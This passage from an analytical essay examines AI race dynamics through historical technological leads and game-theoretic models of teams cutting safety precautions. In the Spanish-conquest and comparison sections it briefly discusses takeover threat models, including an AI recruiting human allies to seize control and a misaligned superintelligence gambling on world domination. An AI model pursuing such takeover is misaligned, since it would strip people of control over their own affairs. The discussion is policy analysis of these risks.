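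AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible because computers can easily check whether a program runs faster, while many economically valuable tasks have no such test. A company could then pull far ahead in AI research but gain little economic or military power from that lead.

### What would show that leads are widening

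Short leads at today's pace don't settle what would happen in a fast takeoff. Suppose progress became ten times faster. If followers stayed six months behind, much as in Gan's example, where the lag in months stayed the same, an 8-point gap would grow to 80 points, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Followers might instead stay 8 points behind, as sceptics should expect if copying speeds up along with research, and their lag would then shrink to about 18 days. Nobody has yet observed a tenfold acceleration, so the present figures are compatible with both outcomes.

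Whether AI research by AI widens a lead depends partly on the strength of the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If the loop is weaker than 1 and two developers have the same outside inputs, the follower gains ground even without copying, because further progress gets harder for the leader. If the loop is stronger than 1, the leader improves faster and the gap keeps growing, unless the follower copies enough to offset this. In Sytsma's model, too, extreme dominance depends mostly on whether the gap tends to grow on its own. The estimate of 0.6 for the loop's strength therefore favours the sceptics for now, but it has been rising.

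A better test would compare the leader's best internal model with its rivals' best over several generations, measuring the gap in both points and months. If the gap grew in points but stayed the same in months, the field would be speeding up, and each month of lead would amount to more points. If the gap also grew in months, followers could no longer keep pace.

It would also help to know how much of the speed-up only the leader gets. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub, so much of the benefit already reaches people outside the company. But rivals can't use a model that Anthropic keeps to itself. A company could measure this private advantage by randomly assigning research teams either its unreleased model or the best model a rival could use.

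Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial to measure how extra AI capability affects researchers' work. They also want companies to publish what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they would gain little from more researchers alone, computing power is limiting them.

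## What earlier technological leads brought their holders

No one has held a large lead in transformative AI, but countries and companies have held them in other technologies. Their histories show how long such leads lasted, what the leaders could have done with them, and what they did. The closest parallel is the American nuclear monopoly, because the weapon was new and devastating and America's rival was already hostile.

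### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, 49 months later. For most of that time, the American arsenal was small. It held nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. Until 1948, only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

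American planners doubted that atomic bombs could win a war. In May 1949, a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the bombing to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but it didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its army to stop advancing into Western Europe. A commenter on Grace's summary of Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

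Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman did neither. The monopoly also did not make Stalin cautious everywhere. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb.

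Truman's government instead offered to give up the monopoly, on conditions. A report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed an international authority to control atomic energy from the mines onwards. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, the authority would do its own advanced research because inspectors who only enforced rules might not recognise new dangers. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to OSTI's *International Control*, his one major change was adding "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

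The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted all existing bombs destroyed before inspections began. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

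This was a trust dilemma at best. Historians blame the treaty's failure on both Stalin's distrust and a lack of American enthusiasm. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, and a country that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept a treaty that could leave its rival permanently ahead in knowledge.

Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up with the United States. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, so the United States overestimated its lead by almost four years. Britain, which tested a bomb in 1952, had learned much of what it needed as a partner in the Manhattan Project. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

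The American advantage in usable nuclear weapons kept growing after the monopoly ended. By 1953, the United States had more than 1,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had roughly 100. An American attack could have done far more damage then than in 1947, when the Soviet Union had no bomb. A lead can therefore continue after a monopoly ends, and the only country with a weapon may still have too few to win.

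### How long other strategic leads lasted

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares six technologies that both superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
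| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

Three of the lags are four months or less, and the other three are at least three years. In an 18-month takeoff like the one in Gan's scenario, a three-year lead would let the leader finish before the second project started. With a four-month lead, both projects would be under way for most of the takeoff.

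The figures depend a lot on what counts as arriving. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb is measured to the Soviet Union's test of a two-stage design in November 1955. It had tested a weaker kind of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, only nine months after the American test. For missiles, the table counts the year they entered service, but the Soviet Union led if the measure is the first successful test flight, which it made in August 1957. The one-month lag in human spaceflight compares a Soviet orbit with a suborbital American flight. The first American orbit came ten months after the Soviet one. People would probably have similar arguments about which AI system was the first superintelligence.

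Bostrom notes that technological leads used to last much longer. China kept silk production secret for more than 2,000 years. Globalisation and surveillance may shorten leads further, but he doubts they will disappear, because some projects will have better people or better luck. Even a rival that can watch the leader closely may need months to switch to the leader's approach.

Some leads remain secret until they are over. Academic researchers published two of the central ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. This case may be a closer parallel to AI than the atomic bomb is, because the discoveries were mathematical and needed no new factories. It also shows that a government can be years ahead on an important idea without gaining any obvious power from it.

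### Warships and factories

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first comparable ship, Nassau, followed in October 1909, so Britain led by just under three years. Other navies were already planning similar ships, and once Germany could see the result, it could copy the basic idea without learning any secrets.

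Britain's Dreadnought made older ships much less valuable. Kokotajlo goes too far in including it among the ships that made older fleets obsolete, by which he means roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Germany still took six older battleships to the Battle of Jutland in 1916. But Britain had more older ships than anyone else, so by moving first it partly wiped out its own advantage and gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start.

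Britain didn't use its brief lead in dreadnoughts to attack Germany. Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the Dreadnought, had suggested sinking the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, but King Edward VII thought the idea mad. Britain stayed ahead until the First World War by building more ships than Germany year after year. Its shipyards and its willingness to pay for new ships mattered more than how early it launched the first dreadnought.

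Britain's lead in industry lasted far longer, from the late eighteenth century until the United States and Germany overtook it around 1900. Britain tried to keep its methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but neither measure worked. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left in 1789, and built spinning machines in Rhode Island.

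At its peak, Britain made a little under a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. It used its wealth and steam-powered gunboats to expand its empire and force China to open its ports, but it couldn't dictate to France or Germany. Kokotajlo accepts that several countries always stayed near the technological frontier and kept one another in check. He thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't resisted.

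Industrial technology brought domination, but the leading countries shared it. The biggest losers were societies too far behind to copy the new methods quickly, rather than the country in second place. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this, which is that imitation helps a follower that is close behind, but one that falls too far back may lack the tools and knowledge to use the leader's discoveries. If AI followed the same course, China could keep up with the United States while many other countries lost much of their power to both.

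### The Spanish conquests

Small Spanish forces overthrew much larger states in Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532 with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. The two sides' technologies had developed separately for thousands of years, so the Spanish lead can't be measured in months.

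Historians attribute much of Spain's success against the Aztecs and Incas to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new ruler, before the final siege. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside the Spaniards and vastly outnumbered them. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two claimants to the throne. Inca rulers then held out in the mountains until 1572, and their forces learned to use captured horses and guns.

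Kokotajlo answered the point about allies in a comment on Grace's summary. He thinks an AI trying to take over would also find people to help it. The takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. He still thinks it is fair to say that a few hundred men twice conquered empires of millions.

Kokotajlo is right that needing allies doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. The Spaniards' allies also show why a coalition against the strongest newcomer may never form. The Tlaxcalans feared the Aztecs, whom they knew, more than a few hundred strangers, and they later became subjects of Spain themselves. But the Spaniards also benefited from smallpox, which they had brought unintentionally, so the conquests can't show that superior technology and cunning would have been enough. The conquests are also a poor guide to a race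 between the United States and China, which have similar technology and watch each other closely. They are more relevant to Kokotajlo's main worry, an unaligned AI with abilities that people have never faced before.

### What happens to companies that enter a market first

Business researchers have studied many more leads than military historians have. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) identified three main ways a company can benefit from being first. It can stay ahead in technology through patents or experience, take scarce resources before others need them, or win customers who would find it expensive or difficult to switch. In an encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage* (2010), Lieberman added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. He also warned that technological leadership is hard to keep where progress is fast, because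 rivals have more chances to overtake the leader.

Followers have advantages too. They can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, let the pioneer pay to educate customers, and enter the market once it is clear which design people want. An established company with factories and a sales force may do best to wait until then.

Early studies made pioneers look very successful, with average market shares of about 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these studies had missed the pioneers that failed. One widely used database covered only surviving businesses and relied on their own accounts of their history, and 52% of those businesses called themselves pioneers.

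Golder and Tellis searched books and articles, many written when each market was young, for the first company to sell each kind of product in 50 categories, from cameras to video games. Their main results cover 36 categories, because the other 14 were too old for them to identify the pioneer reliably. They also recorded which company led each market when it began to grow quickly, and called it the early leader.

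| Outcome in 36 product categories | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years, and the typical pioneer led for only five years. In mainframe computers, for example, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

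The columns differ partly because a company had to succeed to count as an early leader. Many other late entrants presumably failed. The results for pioneers are more convincing. Golder and Tellis deliberately included some categories with famous or long-lasting leaders, which should have favoured pioneers, yet nearly half the pioneers still failed. Those that survived had an average market share of only 19%. But market share doesn't measure profit, and a pioneer that disappeared may have made good money first.

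Later research hasn't settled the question. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon reviewed 66 earlier tests in 1997 and found that 54 supported an advantage for first movers. But the advantage vanished when they excluded tests that used market share or several other questionable methods, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The article also describes a study of European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks. Their advantages in market share and profit disappeared when the third generation arrived, and AI companies release new generations far more often than mobile phone companies do.

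Network effects are the main exception. Suppose an established service has N₁ users and a newcomer has N₂, each user adds b to the value of a service for everyone else on it, and switching costs k. If people use only one service, a customer will move only when the newcomer's product is better by more than

k + b(N₁ − N₂).

If b is zero, a newcomer's product only has to be better by enough to make switching worthwhile. If b is large, even a much better product may fail because people don't want to join before others do, and one company can dominate for a long time. But the formula depends on the number of users, not the date of entry. Facebook and Google both entered after competitors and won by gathering users while the market was still open.

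For now, the advantage of having more users seems small for AI models, since a chatbot answers one person about equally well whether or not that person's friends use it. The advantage could grow if AI agents worked best with other agents from the same company, or if developers with more users learned much more from them.

### How far the comparisons carry

These cases are a biased sample. People remember a contest as a race when two sides finished close together, so collections of famous races tend to contain short leads. Stories of conquest have the opposite bias, because people cite successful expeditions as precedents for world domination and leave out failures like Pánfilo de Narváez's. He led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Golder and Tellis corrected for this kind of error by searching for forgotten pioneers. No one has done the same for strategic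 technologies, so the median of Bostrom's six lags, 20 months, is a poor basis for predicting the next one.

The American decision not to attack is also weak evidence about what a future leader would do. Some of the restraint was moral, but the United States also had few bombs, a war-weary public and European allies it couldn't protect. A leader that could disable its rivals without killing anyone would have fewer reasons to hold back. Bostrom also thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. An AI with different goals might accept an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, a gamble that a government might refuse.

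Transformative AI differs most from earlier technologies in that it could do its own research, whereas an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better one. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, argues that if an intelligence explosion greatly accelerated progress, gaps like those between the first nuclear powers would let the leader secure a monopoly. He argues that this would take far less money and loss of life than the United States would have needed to preserve its nuclear monopoly.

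If research went ten times faster, a five-month lead would bring as much progress as the four-year American nuclear monopoly did. But even that monopoly didn't put the Soviet Union at America's mercy, because the United States was short of bombs and bombers rather than knowledge. AI would remove part of that obstacle, because a developer can run a new model on all its suitable chips as soon as training ends, whereas making plutonium took years. The model would help immediately with research or hacking, but weapons would still take time to build.

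## How the size of the prize sets the risk that racing teams accept

A government that hopes to repeat the American nuclear monopoly, this time with enough power to win, will probably face rivals with the same hope. The decision rule treats a rival's level of safety as fixed, but a rival may cut its precautions to win the prize, which gives everyone else a reason to cut theirs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out where this process stops.

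### How teams choose their precautions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and it chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe for everyone. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0. They call e "enmity", and it is the same quantity as W, the winner's advantage. Catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing, so C is 0.

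The value of µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 0.5, the weakest possible team could beat the strongest if it dropped all its precautions and the strongest kept all of its own, but at µ = 2 it could not.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε. This has two effects:

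- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

s = µ/(en)

if µ is less than en. If µ is equal to or greater than en, every team takes full precautions. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − s. At µ = 0.5, it takes these values:

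| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 75% | 90% |
| e = 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| e = 0.25 | 0% | 60% |

A bigger prize makes the race more dangerous because each team gains more from overtaking the others. Adding teams also raises the danger, since each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. Rational teams in this model can easily accept risks that large.

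The teams gain nothing by accepting this danger, because they all cut their precautions equally and each still wins with probability 1/n. With two teams and e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

These figures depend on C being 0. If catastrophe is worse than getting nothing, lowering safety by ε costs a team ε(1 + C)/n, while the gain stays the same. The result becomes

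s = µ(1 + C)/(en).

With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 1, the risk falls from 75% to 50% when C is 1, and to zero when C is 3. As in the decision rule, the prize matters only relative to 1 + C. Fear of catastrophe had no such effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because the states there could choose when to deploy but not how safe to be. Roussel and colleagues also let catastrophe be worse than losing, and give this as one reason their model can produce a trust dilemma.

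### What the teams know about one another

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its best safety level is

s = x/(en − e + 1),

or 1 if that is lower. A strong team can afford precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one has to gamble. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two, Δ, matters. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader is therefore secure if s is at most Δ/e, so it chooses the lower of Δ/e and 1. A leader that is only slightly ahead has to drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

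The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 1, µ = 0.5 | e = 0.25, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 83% | 73% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 83% | 42% |

In the first column of results, the race is perfectly safe only when the teams know nothing about capabilities. When they know every team's capability, the gap between them is too small for full precautions in three quarters of races. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But this example uses µ = 2, the lowest value at which two teams with e = 1 and no information take full precautions, so it shows the benefit of ignorance at its largest.

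The last column suggests that a small prize may not be enough to make the race safe. At e = 0.25, ignorant teams take no risk, but teams that know their own capability face a 73% chance of catastrophe. Their scores all fall within 0.1 of one another, so a small cut in precautions can make a large difference to a team's chances of winning. Reducing enmity still helps, but much less than the case of complete ignorance suggests.

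In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI developers knew their own resources but knew so little about how to build powerful AI that they were in effect ignorant of their own capability. The assumption of complete ignorance is harder to defend now that developers can compare their public models on dozens of tests, though they know less about one another's unreleased models.

Adding rivals can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the weak teams that gamble are unlikely to win a large race. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

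### Luck, losers and laggards

The model is much simpler than a real race. Each team chooses its precautions once and can't take more care later if the danger becomes easier to see. Precautions only slow a team down, whereas in reality some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The teams can't attack one another or make agreements. Nobody has measured µ for real AI projects, so the percentages are not forecasts.

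Two further assumptions are that the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both for a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a better score is. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. At m = 60, it wins almost always, as in the original model.

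Luck generally makes the race safer, since teams have less reason to give up precautions for a lead that may not bring victory. It also changes the effect of information. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own, only if m is above about 6. When m is lower, openness makes the race safer, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop gambling, and two states that learn they are close have less to gain from cutting corners. The race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capabilities than when each knows only its own.

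Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the Americans thought they were behind and hurried to build more. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode shows that a false belief about being behind can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence about precautions because it concerns the number of missiles each side built, not their safety.

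The risk looks higher if the loser's project can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose that overall safety is the average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels, instead of the winner's alone. Each state's precautions still slow it down by the full amount, but they provide only half of the overall safety. With no information, µ = 0.5, e = 1 and no luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula then halves each side's safety level, which raises the risk from 75% to 87.5%. This version seems closer to AI, where a follower's experiments could go wrong before anyone has won.

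*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time. Two states gradually learn more about a technology, and at each stage they can wait or deploy it. The most powerful version a state can build is more likely to win, but it is also the least understood and so more likely to cause a disaster. A state that learns enough can deploy without any risk.

A lagging state's behavior depends on the size of the prize and how far behind it is. It waits if the prize is modest or it has little chance of winning. It may deploy at once if losing would be terrible and it has a reasonable chance with what it already knows. The most dangerous race can therefore be one with a clear leader and a capable laggard. If that laggard catches up, it can compete with an AI system it understands better, and the risk falls. Armstrong and colleagues instead conclude that close races are more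 dangerous because in their model, when capabilities are public, a laggard can't win by luck and a large gap lets the leader be careful.

Safety research that only partly solves alignment can also make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version of the technology. Below about 17%, both states always use it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% neither state uses it until one has fully mastered the technology. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use it, making a disaster more likely overall. The percentages come from an invented example, and the problem is smaller when enmity is high, because hostile states would already be using the dangerous version.

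### Racing against a careless rival

An actor may want to win because it thinks it would be more careful than its rival, even if it doesn't mind who receives the benefits. When W is zero, the decision rule permits any risk up to 1 − q, the risk from the rival's project, so if q is 0.5, the actor should accept a risk of up to 50%.

The two motives separate neatly. Winning rather than losing is worth

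s − (1 − e)q = (s − q) + eq,

where s is the actor's own safety and q is its rival's. The first term, s − q, is the value of replacing a less safe project with a safer one. The second, eq, is the value of the prize. Between equally careful rivals, only the prize remains.

Concern about a careless rival can justify some cuts in precautions, but fewer than a large prize does. Suppose an actor has an even chance of winning and would be safe with probability 90%, while its rival would be safe with probability 50%. The table shows how likely the actor's victory must become for a cut to be worthwhile.

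| Own safety reduced from 90% to | Chance of winning needed, e = 0 | Chance of winning needed, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 56% |
| 70% | 100% | 64% |

When e is 0, each cut in safety makes winning worth less to the actor. Once safety has fallen to 70%, the actor would be no better off than before the cuts, even if it were certain to win. When e is 1, it can still gain from cutting further.

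Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when one state minds disasters more than its rival does. The more careful state takes fewer precautions than it would against a rival like itself. They suggest that democracies would usually be the more careful side, since they tend to try harder to limit casualties in war. But that tendency is weak evidence of how a secret AI project would treat its safety tests.

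The motive is most dangerous when both sides have it. Suppose two projects would each carry a 30% chance of catastrophe, but each puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 50%. By those estimates, both should race even if W is zero. Whichever won, the risk would be 30%, or higher if haste had weakened precautions, yet the winner would believe it had cut the risk from 50% to 20%.

Even if several equally safe developers make honest, unbiased but imperfect estimates of their own risk, the one that underestimates it most will be the most willing to deploy.

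*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show what a careful leader must do. Safety research extends the range of capability that a developer can handle safely, while AI research raises the capability it has reached. If capability is about to leave the safe range, the developer must stop raising it. A careful actor's lead therefore makes the world safer only if the actor is willing to use it up by waiting, and an actor that rushed to get the lead may have little of it left to use.

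The argument that a careful actor should try to win is sound if that actor really is safer than its rivals and will slow down once it is ahead. The same argument implies that it should share its safety methods and let an equally careful rival win. An actor that would refuse either probably wants the prize as well as safety.

### Sharing the prize

If the prize drives the race, sharing it should slow the race down. Gan estimates how much, separating the effect of competition between companies from the effect of each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. If a common rule set the research effort of three racing companies to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

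Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of that difference in risk, but removing it second closes less. The average over the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These shares also depend on how sensitive Gan assumes the companies are to the contest. Gan chooses a value that makes them put half of their computing power into research, so the contest has to account for whatever the other motives can't explain.

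In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. A plan to share the prize would therefore need most or all of the competitors to join.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies such a plan. Under a windfall clause, which other researchers proposed in 2020, companies promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to give up its profits alone.

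Bova and colleagues add the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Companies may like the chosen causes less than they like keeping the money, and d measures how much less, from 0 (the donation is as good as keeping it) to 1 (the donation is as bad as a catastrophe). The clause reduces enmity from e to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

For two ignorant companies with µ = 0.5, e = 1 and d = 0.5, the risk without a clause is 75% and each company's expected payoff is 0.125. If both pledge 86% of the prize, enmity (e) falls to 0.25 and the risk falls to zero. Each company's expected payoff then rises to about 0.5, four times as much, even though the winner gives away most of the prize.

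Bova and colleagues' results mainly cover companies that will know one another's capabilities during the race. In their standard example, with two companies, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk is 23% without a clause. Pledging the whole prize removes the risk, and the companies gain by signing in advance if d is at most about 0.4. In more dangerous races, they would accept causes they like less. The limit on d rises to about 0.7 if e is 1, and nearly as high if there are five companies and e stays at 0.5.

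Companies can also agree to a clause after they learn who is ahead. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 60% without a clause, and d is 0.5. A pledge of 57% would let it take full precautions and still win. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, so it should sign. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway has no such reason to sign.

Bova and colleagues take the appeal of these late agreements as evidence that companies would keep their early promises once they knew their positions. Their formulas don't support this in the standard example. If d is 0.4 and both companies have pledged everything, the leader can expect 0.6 under the clause. It would do better without the clause in about 72% of races, because it would often be far enough ahead to win with safety above 60%. In a very dangerous race, with e = 1 and µ = 0.5, the leader would never want to withdraw.

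### Whether the winner would pay

A harder problem is enforcing the promise after the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that enormous profits might make a company powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. If d is above zero, the winner would prefer to keep the money, and paying it out could no longer make the race safer because the race would be over.

Doubt that the winner will keep the pledge weakens it from the start. In this model, a pledge that companies expect the winner to honour with probability h works like a fully trusted pledge h times as large. In the example with two ignorant companies, the 86% pledge removes all the risk if both companies trust it fully. If they think the winner has a 25% chance of paying, it works like a fully trusted pledge of 21%, and the risk is still about 72%.

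A promise to share the prize is least credible when the prize is largest. A company that wins more of the market still has to obey courts, tax authorities and its own government, so a windfall clause could hold it to a promise to share its profits. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore all of them. A state has no court above it even before it wins, and it can't divide military supremacy with a rival as easily as a company can divide its profits.

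The leader could share some of the benefits during the race instead of promising to share them later. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader passes on some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it holds only for some sizes of gap between the two. A dominant winner could cancel shares in a company or stop making payments, but it could not take back knowledge that rivals had already received.

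But the leader has a reason to keep sharing only while it needs something from the laggard. If it expects to gain a decisive advantage next year, the laggard's threat to resume racing deters it much less. To make a longer promise believable, the leader would have to give others some lasting power over it, such as control of the chips its AI runs on, and do so before it became strong enough to take that power back.

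## When rivals can watch each other and respond

A leader that still needs something from its rivals has to think about how they will react. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves this out, because each team chooses its precautions once and never sees what the others do next. In three economic models from 2026, the race unfolds over time, and in two of them competitors can respond to what they see.

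In all three, a catastrophe leaves every competitor with nothing, whoever causes it. C is therefore zero, as it was earlier when two equal sides faced a prisoner's dilemma. Competitors can still hold back when they can respond to each other, because a rival may react before anyone has won everything, and because companies that stop advancing can keep the profits they already have.

### When a company should stop

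*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, both face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Once both have stopped, this rate falls to zero.

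Suppose that a firm's rival has already stopped. Advancing for another month raises the firm's profit in every later month, but a catastrophe would wipe out all of those profits. If the extra month would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk, the firm should go on. In general, it should continue as long as

proportional gain in profit from advancing > hazard rate.

This decision depends on how steeply profit rises with progress. Multiplying all profits by ten doesn't change it, because the firm then has ten times as much to gain and to lose.

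If the firms can observe each other perfectly, this rule also limits how far they race. Once the hazard rate exceeds the gain from pulling ahead of a level rival, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop at once. Stopping therefore ends the danger without giving the rival a lead. Waiting for the rival to stop first is pointless, because the last firm to stop doesn't gain a lead either.

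The limit can still be dangerously high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 per period and grows by about half every period. Better technology makes the market more valuable, and a number γ measures how much of the market goes to the firm that is ahead. Their formulas give these results:

| γ | Market share with a one-period lead | Latest stopping time | Chance of catastrophe by then |
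|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 periods | 22% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.5 periods | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 3.5 periods | 78% |

If the firms could agree on one stopping time, they would choose 1.0 periods in every row of the table, because two firms that advance together take no customers from each other. Without an agreement, each firm goes further because it counts the customers it would win and ignores its rival's loss. The table gives upper limits on when the race ends. At γ = 1, the last firm stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 periods.

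### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Now suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rate is 1 per period, so a race lasts one period on average before catastrophe. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.7 times.

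Racing forever is terrible for both firms, but it is an equilibrium if news that one has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach the other. A firm that expects its rival to race until it hears this news gains nothing by stopping, because the catastrophe would probably come before the rival stopped too. Stopping together is also an equilibrium in this case. With faster news, every equilibrium ends with the firms stopping, although each would prefer the other to stop first and they may race for too long before they do.

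A delay fifteen times as long as the average wait for catastrophe is extreme, so slow news alone looks like a weak reason to expect an endless race. It is a stronger reason when actors are impatient. The example uses a discount rate of 10% per period, and at 50% the critical delay would be three periods.

Doubt about whether the rival is rational is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that some firms are rational, while others never stop, whatever they see. A rational firm doesn't know which kind it faces. The table uses the same example to show the minimum probability it must assign to its rival being rational.

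| Average delay in the news | Both always race | Either outcome is possible | Stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
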